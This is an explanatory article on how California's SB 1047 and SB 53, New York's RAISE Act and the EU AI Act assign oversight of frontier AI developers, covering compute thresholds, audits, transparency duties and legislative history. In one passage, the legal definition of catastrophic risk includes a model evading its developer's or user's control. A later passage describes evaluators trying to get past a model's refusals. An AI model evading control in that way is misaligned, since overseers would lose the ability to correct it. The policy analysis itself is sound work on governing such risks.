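# How SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act divide the oversight of frontier AI developers

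## What does a law have to settle when it sets up oversight of AI developers?

Frontier AI regulation applies to companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four texts have shaped it most. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union regulates the same companies in one part of its much broader AI Act. All four put safety duties on developers, but they differ over whether a public regulator, an outside auditor or anyone who reads what the company publishes is left to find out if it has met those duties.

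### Which models and which companies

A frontier model ordinarily means one at the edge of what AI can do. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Fist distinguished this moving sense of the term from a fixed one, which covers any model above a certain level of risk, however far the field has advanced since. Neither sense is easy to write into a statute, so legislators have used a measurable stand-in, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations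 is presumed to be among the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties.

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in data centres, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would take a year to perform 10^26 operations.

Heim and Koessler also give the fullest case for compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can verify it without learning how the model works. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. Direct tests of dangerous capabilities track risk better, but they are harder to carry out and come too late for a developer to know in advance whether the law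 applies. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models the bill did not cover might prove as dangerous as the large ones it did, or more so. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending more computation when it is used, which a count of training operations leaves out. Its smaller sibling, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. The objection has force, but SB 53 kept the 10^26 figure. California's legislature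 recorded in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks later and may then need further legislation.

A law also has to settle which computation counts toward a model's total. The two American statutes include the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. *Recital 111* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act also includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the same model can have two different totals. Toner and Fist expected developers to exploit such gaps. They pointed to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into small ones.

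A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it increases tenfold, the difference between the European and American thresholds, in about twenty months. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself, and can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, in annual reports due from January 2027.

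SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act add a test of company size. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but only large ones must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out the company's own rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan would let features of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research, decide whether the law applies at all, because some dangers belong to the company as a whole, including theft of its research secrets and sabotage by an insider. Revenue is a cruder test of those dangers than spending, since a well-funded developer with little revenue has only the lighter duties however much it spends on training.

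### What harms the laws aim at

These laws leave most complaints about AI, such as discrimination or job losses, to other rules. SB 53 calls a risk catastrophic if it is significant, if a developer could foresee it, and if a frontier model would play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York copied this definition. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", and its June 2024 version set the financial threshold at $500 million.

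The European category is wider. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list sets no threshold for deaths or monetary damage, which gives a regulator more room for judgement and a developer less certainty.

### The choices in every design

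Once a legislature has decided which developers a law covers, it must settle who examines them, what the examiner may see, what standard applies, when the examination takes place, who chooses the examiner and who pays, and what happens if the examiner finds a fault.

A law has to settle who inspects developers. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Public bodies did more of the auditing where potential harm to outsiders was severe and uncertain, where the evidence was sensitive, and where verification was costly. Aviation regulators help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the state supervises the auditors. The comparison is a guide to what governments usually do, but it did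 not measure which regimes worked. The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models and that private firms, under public oversight, handle much of the rest. Even with this division of work, a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

An examiner's access determines how much they can discover. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes four layers of evidence: how a company says it governs itself, the internal reports and documents that put those policies into practice, what staff say actually happens, and the technical systems. An examiner confined to the first layer mostly sees what the company chose to write down. Deeper access increases the security risk, because each outsider who handles sensitive material could leak it. The paper cites a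 study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020.

The standard an examiner applies matters as much as the examiner's access. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether that framework is good enough for the danger. A company with weak rules can pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. The advocacy group ARI, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, argues that no law in force requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risk. That claim fits the American statutes better than the EU AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

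A law also has to settle when checks take place. A check before release can keep a dangerous model off the market but causes delay, while a check afterwards can draw on what the model did in use. The findings of either can become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies change their systems so often that an accurate conclusion may mislead within days or weeks. It proposes continuous monitoring, with new reviews after major changes. It also notes that a model can cause harm inside the company without ever reaching the public, in which case a rule tied to release comes too late.

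An auditor whom the developer selects and pays has a reason to please that developer. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise their terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient firm, and impose waiting periods on people who move between the industry and its auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Public oversight needs funding too, and New York's amended law charges large frontier developers for the cost of the state's oversight office.

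Finally, the law has to settle what happens after a bad finding. The finding might go only to the company's board, or it might become public, lead to a fine, or delay a release until the company has fixed the fault. These consequences differ greatly in severity. A developer racing its competitors, for example, may prefer a modest fine to a month's delay.

### Three forms of oversight

Most combinations of these choices lean towards one of three types.

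Under direct supervision, a public body itself demands information, examines the company or its model, and orders changes. The clearest example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes what the office can do if, for example, it doubts that a model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks are sound. It can require the provider's technical documents. If these are insufficient, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the provider to strengthen the safeguards or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. At each step, it can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

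In a third-party audit, an outside body, usually hired by the developer, checks whether the developer has complied with the law or with its own safety rules. SB 1047 included such a scheme for part of its time in the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (June 2024), starting in 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. An auditor might turn each promise in the company's safety rules into a specific item to verify. For example, if the company has promised to test for biological weapons risk before every release, the auditor would look for the dated results and ask the staff responsible whether they saw them.

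A transparency mandate such as SB 53 requires the developer to publish its safety rules and results but appoints no examiner. A prosecutor can seek penalties if the developer fails to publish, makes false statements or breaks its published rules. Suppose a large developer publishes a promise to run that same biological test but skips it, and an employee reports this. California's attorney general can then bring a civil action, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The attorney general judges evidence that somebody else has usually had to find, which is why the law also protects whistleblowers.

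None of these measures relies on only one kind of overseer. SB 53 requires developers to send some confidential reports to a state office, SB 1047 at first relied on a public body to accredit its auditors, and the EU AI Act lets the AI Office bring in outside experts.

### Auditing a company and testing a model

People outside a developer may also test its model, which is different from auditing the company. An external evaluation measures what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluator might ask the model for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, try to get around its refusals, and have specialists judge whether the answers would be useful in practice. A compliance auditor examines the company's conduct: whether it ran the tests it had promised, whether the results reached the people who approved the release, and whether it restricted access to the model's weights,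 the numerical parameters that a thief would take.

Testing a model and checking whether its developer followed its own procedures can give different results. A company that ignored all its procedures may still release a harmless model, and one that followed them fully may release a dangerous model because the procedures were poor. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole organisation by a test of one component, since risk also depends on computing hardware, security and how managers make decisions.

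Researchers do not use "audit" and "evaluation" consistently. Stein and colleagues count evaluations as a kind of audit, and Brundage and colleagues include both activities in "frontier AI auditing". When reading these laws, it is safer to reserve "audit" for checking whether a company kept its commitments. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. Readers learn something about testing from this disclosure, but the requirement does not make any outsider responsible for checking the developer's commitments.

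### Timeline

The SB 1047 dates come from the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and a legislative tracker by Tech Policy Press. The RAISE Act dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

- 7 February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force, with its duties due to apply in stages.
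- 15 August 2024: Amendments to SB 1047 remove the proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the amendments to the RAISE Act agreed with the legislature.
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models begin.
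- 1 January 2027: The RAISE Act takes effect.

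## How did SB 1047 move from a state regulator to hired auditors?

The California legislature amended SB 1047 ten times before passing it, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the last amendment to 22 August 2024. In February, Senator Wiener had proposed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to collect certificates from developers and write safety standards. Private audits would have been optional. Amendments in June, July and August removed the Division and required every developer of a covered model to hire an auditor once a year.

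### The February bill

Wiener's first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), relied on developers to judge their own models. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out the model having a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. If it could, the developer made a "positive safety determination", gave the Division its reasons in a certificate under penalty of perjury, and was exempt from most of the other duties.

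A developer that could not rule out the danger had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, and send the Division a copy. Each year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify to the Division that the company was complying. The developer also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours.

The Division's main power was to issue guidance. Developers without a positive safety determination had to implement all "covered guidance", which included the Division's publications, federal guidance and industry best practice. Their protocols also had to meet any further criteria the Division set. The Division could therefore have tightened the rules without new legislation.

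The Division would have had few ways to check whether a certificate was true. It could decide what information an annual certificate had to contain, and it could demand customer records from operators of large computing clusters. But the bill did not let it test a model, inspect a developer's offices or order a change. If it suspected a violation, it could only advise the attorney general, who could sue the developer. Even at the start, SB 1047 offered much weaker direct supervision than the EU's AI Office now provides.

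Auditors had a small role in this version. A developer had to audit how well it was following its protocol, "including through third parties as appropriate", and the developer decided what was appropriate. The Division would also accredit private firms, for three years at a time, to certify that developers followed its standards, but no provision required a developer to hire one.

The Senate changed little about this arrangement. The California Legislature's text of 8 April kept the Division in the Department of Technology and the same wording on audits. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the same title (2024) describes one addition, a protection for honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly judged its model safe would still count as compliant if it told the Division within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements. The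 Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

### June: no release without a certificate

The first large change came in the Assembly, California's lower house, where the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection kept the Division's accreditation scheme but made its use compulsory. From 2028, developers would need a certificate from an accredited auditor to use or release a covered model.

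The committee also removed the provision that let developers exempt themselves. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, had pointed out that developers had to judge a model before training it, even though only tests on the trained model could support that judgement. The committee agreed that this was confusing. It also saw little sense in treating all models above a threshold as risky and then letting some of their developers opt out. Its amendments required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol and assess the risks, so all of them would eventually be audited.

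The Division's second new task was to adjust the compute thresholds, starting in 2027. In June 2024 the most advanced models used only about a tenth of the computation that the bill required for coverage. The committee thought the threshold could prove too high, because models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous, or too low, because models trained with 10^26 might be harmless and create a great deal of pointless work for the Division.

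The committee was more worried about the threshold for fine-tuning. The bill held the original developer responsible for a model until somebody else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation needed to train a covered model. Yet OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. According to leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens. A small amount of fine-tuning might therefore make a safe model unsafe long before responsibility passed to the person who did it.

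These two tasks would have let the Division decide which companies the law covered and, through its choice of auditors, how strictly the law applied. The committee therefore placed the Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three members, from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, subject to Senate confirmation. The Assembly and the Senate would each appoint one. The committee also moved the Division from the Department of Technology to its parent body, the Government Operations Agency.

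This version of SB 1047 would have had an effect close to licensing, because a company could not have released a finished model until a state-approved auditor was satisfied. No other version of the bill let an outsider hold up a release. The committee insisted that the bill did not create a state licensing regime, which was strictly true because the state would have issued no permits. The developer would still have chosen and paid the auditor, but accreditation would have offered some protection against leniency, since the Division could refuse to renew it for a firm that issued certificates too easily.

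### July: an annual audit instead

This arrangement lasted about two weeks. The 3 July text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* deleted both the certificate and the accreditation scheme. Instead, from 2028, a developer would have to hire a third-party auditor every year to write a report, and send the latest report to the Division with its annual certification. The Division would publish guidance on good auditing but would no longer approve the auditors.

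The audit was still compulsory, but releases no longer depended on it. A developer could launch a model just after one audit and run it for most of a year before the next. If the auditor then found a violation, they would record it in their report and recommend improvements. The bill still banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the developer would judge that risk without needing anyone else's agreement. The state had also lost its simplest way to keep careless auditors out of the market.

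### August: the end of the Division

The next objections came from Anthropic (2024), which the bill would have regulated. On 23 July it wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes, including eliminating the Division.

Anthropic first objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. The July bill allowed the state to sue a developer for an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been hurt. Enforcing that rule required the Division to define an adequate protocol, and Anthropic thought the science was too young for this. Anthropic's chief executive and other leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company also argued that a state office with no experience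 of building frontier models might require the wrong precautions, and that the office's mandate was so broad that its political views might affect the result.

The company proposed that developers write and publish their own protocols. Under this proposal, before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer was liable. The state would not need the Division because it would have so little to prescribe. The letter did not ask the legislature to remove the audit.

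Anthropic's account of its own difficulties is good evidence against detailed rules but weaker evidence against a public inspector, since state officials could have checked whether companies followed their own protocols without dictating their contents. Liability is also a limited substitute, because a lawsuit begins only after people have been hurt, and a company might be unable to pay for damage on the scale the bill was meant to prevent.

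Wiener accepted much of the proposal. He removed the Division because stakeholders were worried about "excessive institutional overhead", Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors. The existing Government Operations Agency took over what Calvin called the Division's three most important responsibilities: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors.

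The final text kept the Board and expanded it from five members to nine. It added seats for experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It kept the seats for industry and the open-source community, gave two to academics, and let the Senate Rules Committee fill the other two. No member could have a financial interest in a company the Board regulated, so the industry member could hardly have come from a large frontier developer. The Board had to approve the Agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect, but it had no power over individual developers.

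The Division's duties varied across earlier versions of the bill. The table shows what happened to the main ones in the version that the legislature passed.

| Duty planned for the Division | In the final bill |
|---|---|
| Review developers' annual certifications and publish a summary | Vanished. Developers sent statements of compliance to the attorney general, who had no duty to review or summarise them. |
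| Advise the attorney general on possible violations | Vanished. |
| Accredit auditors | Vanished in July. From August the Agency had to write binding rules for audits instead. |
| Adjust the compute thresholds | Moved to the Agency, subject to the Board's approval. |
| Issue safety guidance | Moved to the Agency, subject to the Board's approval. Developers had to consider it but did not have to follow it. |
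| Levy fees to cover its costs | Vanished. |
| Publish anonymised reports of safety incidents | Vanished. Developers reported incidents to the attorney general. |
| Advise on AI emergencies | Vanished. |
| Draft model jury instructions | Vanished, though the bill itself now listed factors for courts to weigh, such as the quality of a developer's protocol. |

The tasks that remained all involved writing rules, and no one was assigned to review what developers submitted. The attorney general would receive the documents, but the bill provided no specialist staff to study them and no fees to pay for any. The auditor was now the only outsider required to inspect the company every year.

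### How the final audit would have worked

The enrolled text, which is the version that the legislature sent to the governor, sets out the procedure in detail. Under this final *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an audit would have run as follows:

1. Every year from 1 January 2026, the developer hires a third-party auditor to examine whether it has complied with the bill's safety duties.
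2. The developer gives the auditor whatever unredacted material the audit requires.
3. The auditor writes a report. It must assess in detail the steps that the developer took to comply, identify any violations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The lead auditor signs it.
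4. The developer publishes the report and sends a copy to the attorney general. It may redact only what it reasonably needs to withhold to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that the law makes confidential.
5. The attorney general may demand the unredacted report, which the state's public records law would not oblige the office to release.
6. The developer keeps the full report for as long as the model is publicly available and for five years afterwards.

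The duties to be audited included taking "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, and a company's protocol had to be good enough to meet that standard. The auditor would therefore have had to check whether the company kept its own promises and whether those promises were adequate, which Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review. This second check would have made the reports more informative but harder to write, because two competent auditors might disagree about what reasonable care requires in a field with few settled practices.

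Before August, the bill would have had developers send their protocols and audit reports only to the Division. With the Division gone, the August amendments required developers to publish redacted versions of both. Calvin expected the auditors also to check that companies did not redact too much.

The August amendments moved the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026, but gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2027 to issue the binding rules that were meant to secure the audits' integrity and independence. The Agency could have acted early, but the Board that had to approve its rules would not have had its nine members until 1 January 2026, the day the audit duty began. For up to a year, auditors would have had to rely on unspecified "best practices for auditors", and a developer could have picked its first auditor before the state had decided what made an auditor independent.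 The Agency's first guidance on preventing unreasonable risks was not due until January 2027 either. One advantage of the early start was that the Agency could have learned from the first reports before finishing its rules.

The bill let the attorney general seek fines against auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke its audit provisions or the Agency's rules. The fines could reach $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for each later one and $10 million in total for related violations. The bill specifically banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report.

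These clauses show signs of hasty drafting. The clause on fines cites paragraph (6) of the audit provisions, which requires the developer to publish the report, but the ban on misrepresentation is in paragraph (7). This error would have mattered little, because the wording on intentional violations also covered an auditor who knowingly misled readers. The $50,000 limit could have caused a dispute, because it refers only to first violations of the section on computing clusters, and a court would have had to decide what limit applied to an auditor's first offence. The audit provisions also cite the wrong subdivision for the Agency's audit rules.

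### When a developer would have had to pay

The largest penalties in SB 1047 were for developers. For a first violation, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later one. In the July text, these penalties applied to any violation from 2026 on. The August amendments limited them to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

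This threshold was lower than the bill's definition of critical harm, which required mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or something comparably grave. A violation that injured one person would have been enough for the main penalty. But many plausible violations injure nobody, and if a developer had refused to hire an auditor, or had skipped the tests in its protocol without causing harm, the attorney general could not have sought that penalty unless the failure had also created an imminent danger.

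The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction, an order to obey the law, and the August amendments widened that power. The July text had allowed injunctions only for models that had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk, and the final text dropped that condition. After the amendments, the state could seek an order against a developer that had harmed nobody, but could no longer fine it.

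Calvin played down the wider power to seek injunctions, noting that California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the attorney general would have had to meet a high standard. That reassured developers, but it also exposed a weakness in the audit requirement, because a judge might well have doubted that a missing audit report threatened such injury. The bill was stricter with auditors, who could be fined for a misleading report even if no harm followed, than with a developer that never commissioned a report.

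### What companies and supporters said about the final version

Anthropic wrote again on 21 August, this time to Governor Newsom. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Its remaining concerns included the injunctions and the audit.

Anthropic did not expect the audit requirement to restore the Division's powers indirectly, but it was concerned that the ambiguous wording might allow this. Developers only had to consider the Agency's safety guidance, but the Agency would also write binding rules for auditors, who would judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. If those rules had required auditors to measure developers against the guidance, the guidance would have become nearly mandatory. Anthropic also feared that badly designed audits would neglect the most important safety questions.

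Anthropic did not object to outside auditors as such. The same letter lists them among the ways to keep regulation adaptable while the technology changes quickly. Anthropic also warned that transparency alone might not be enough, because a company could publish very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It suggested adding stronger incentives, such as liability, insurance and private regulators.

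OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on the same day, arguing mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models because risks such as biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security. It said that federal agencies had the necessary expertise, and that states competing with them for scarce specialists would weaken both. The company objected to giving enforcement responsibilities to California's attorney general and the Board of Frontier Models, but did not mention the audit.

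Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, since the letter did object to the role of state bodies, though it did not criticise the audit. OpenAI's point about scarce specialists would have been stronger against the Division, which Wiener had already removed. A hired auditor needs expertise too, but the developer pays for it, and the state would have needed only enough people to write the rules and bring cases.

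The bill's opponents in Congress still objected to it after the amendments. In a letter of 19 August to the Speaker of the Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the changes had added flexibility and clarity, but saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, welcomed some of the August changes and regarded others as compromises that weakened it. thezvi saw transparency as the bill's main contribution. Developers would have to publish their plans and test results and undergo yearly audits, so that outsiders could spot a bad plan and press the company to improve it. If pressure failed and the danger was serious enough, the attorney general could seek an injunction. thezvi called the result the best "light-touch bill" anyone could expect.

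That description fits the final text better than the June version. By the end of August, the audit mostly gave information to the public and the attorney general, and others had to decide what to do with it.

### Did the veto turn on oversight?

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it a month later. His veto message mentions the Board of Frontier Models once, in a summary of the bill, and contains no criticism of the board. It does not mention audits, the attorney general's powers or the penalties.

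Newsom objected to the bill's scope and to the evidence behind it. He doubted that a model's size and cost were good guides to its danger. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to "the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted any solution to rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

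Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom's veto message objected mostly to how SB 1047 determined which models it covered, rather than to who would check developers. Every objection in the message would still have applied to a bill without the Board or the audit, because that bill would have covered the same models and ignored the same differences in how people used them. Most of the objections would not have applied if the legislature had kept the Board and the audit but based coverage on demonstrated risk.

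The scope that Newsom criticised came partly from the amendments. The February version had also covered models expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, even if they used less computation. By June the amendments had removed that test, and the bill covered only models that were expensive to train. The Government Operations Agency could have updated the compute thresholds every year, which would have provided some of the adaptability that Newsom wanted. But it could not have lowered the $100 million minimum cost, so the law would still have excluded the cheap, specialised models that worried him.

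The veto message may not fully explain Newsom's decision. A governor chooses which reasons to give in public, and by then OpenAI and several of California's members of Congress had opposed the bill. His later conduct also fits poorly with his stated reasons. In 2025, after receiving a report from experts he had appointed following the veto, he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold but left out the Board and the compulsory audit. This might suggest that the Board and the audit mattered more to him than he had said, but SB 53 was narrower in other ways too, so his signing it does not show which difference persuaded him.

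The record is clearer about the Division, which Wiener removed six weeks before the veto, after Anthropic and others had openly objected to it. Nobody mounted a comparable campaign against the annual audit, which was still in the bill that Newsom vetoed.

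## Why did SB 53 drop the audit and rely on published commitments?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts how California should govern frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Senator Wiener based SB 53 on the report. Supporters of a compulsory audit and supporters of a bill without one both cited it.

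### What the governor's experts recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach. The state would use what developers disclose, because they know more than anyone else about their own models, but outsiders could check those disclosures. The report took no position on any particular bill.

Bommasani and colleagues wanted more disclosure because companies were publishing so little. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on their openness to the public. The developers averaged 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for how they reduced those risks, and 15 percent for the effects of their models in use. Bommasani and colleagues favoured disclosure to the public, not just to officials, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm from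 a technology.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy argued that disclosure was not enough, because a developer can reveal only what it knows, and no developer fully understands the risks of its own models. The report therefore called third-party risk assessment "essential". It cited the energy industry, whose companies had studied the effects of fossil fuels on the climate but had not fully shared the results with policymakers. Independent assessment might have given governments that evidence sooner.

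The California Report on Frontier AI Policy discusses third parties mostly as evaluators of models rather than auditors of companies. It argues that thousands of outside researchers could examine a model from more angles than a company's own staff, and without commercial ties to the company. The main obstacle is legal, because companies' terms of service often forbid such research, and researchers who ignore them risk a ban or a lawsuit. The report favours a safe harbour, a legal protection for good-faith research that more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested in an open letter in March 2024. It also mentions "third-party auditing" approvingly in places, but its eight main principles do not include a duty for companies to hire an auditor.

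Lawmakers could therefore use the report to support quite different bills. SB 53's three sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, backed a version without an audit. In a letter, Secure AI Project and its allies credited the report with four of the bill's ideas: published safety rules, published test results, incident reports and whistleblower protections. An Assembly committee thought the report also supported audits.

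### The audit clause

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, before the final report came out. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), later Assembly amendments added the duties to publish safety rules and report incidents. The 8 July text contained most of these duties but no audit requirement. On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed one, and Wiener agreed.

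The committee argued that a company should not assess itself without independent oversight, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. It acknowledged that few firms could do the audits. Commenters on the Working Group's draft had pointed to missing standards, an immature evaluation industry and the difficulty of getting access to models. The committee replied that governments should help create markets that serve the public when commercial demand does not. It delayed the first audits until 2030, giving the industry four years to prepare.

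From then on, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own safety and security protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to tell. The developer would have had to provide whatever the auditor reasonably needed. The audit team would have needed expertise in corporate compliance and in the technical safety of AI models. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary. An auditor who broke the rules could have faced a penalty of up to $10,000.

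This audit was much weaker than the one in SB 1047, whose auditors would have had to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. The 2030 auditors would have judged the company by its own protocol, however undemanding. The company could have kept the full report to itself, and the attorney general would have published only anonymised information from the summaries. The clause did not define "independent" or tell any state body to do so. Asking the auditors about unclear wording would still have been valuable, because a court would also struggle to enforce a promise that an auditor could not interpret.

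Amendments of 5 September deleted the audit clause, about seven weeks after the committee had proposed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed this deletion first among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but did not say who had objected to the audit or why. It said the audit had been consistent with the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

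The letters that the committee printed do not settle the question either. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed it outright. Their July letters addressed a text with no audit requirement. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies later commented on the September text, which had already dropped the audit. Anthropic supported the bill and preferred its disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, but its letter did not mention audits.

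The shortage of auditors is the clearest objection on record. But the 2030 start date had already partly addressed it, and the audit clause would have placed little burden on developers before then. This suggests that opponents objected more to the audit requirement itself than to its timing, though the committee's account does not prove this. California took up auditing again in separate laws in 2026.

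### What else changed in September

The same amendments narrowed the bill in many other ways. The table compares the version the committee proposed in July with the one that became law.

| Subject | July proposal | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
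| Assessments of risk from models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Highest penalty for one violation | $10 million | $1 million |

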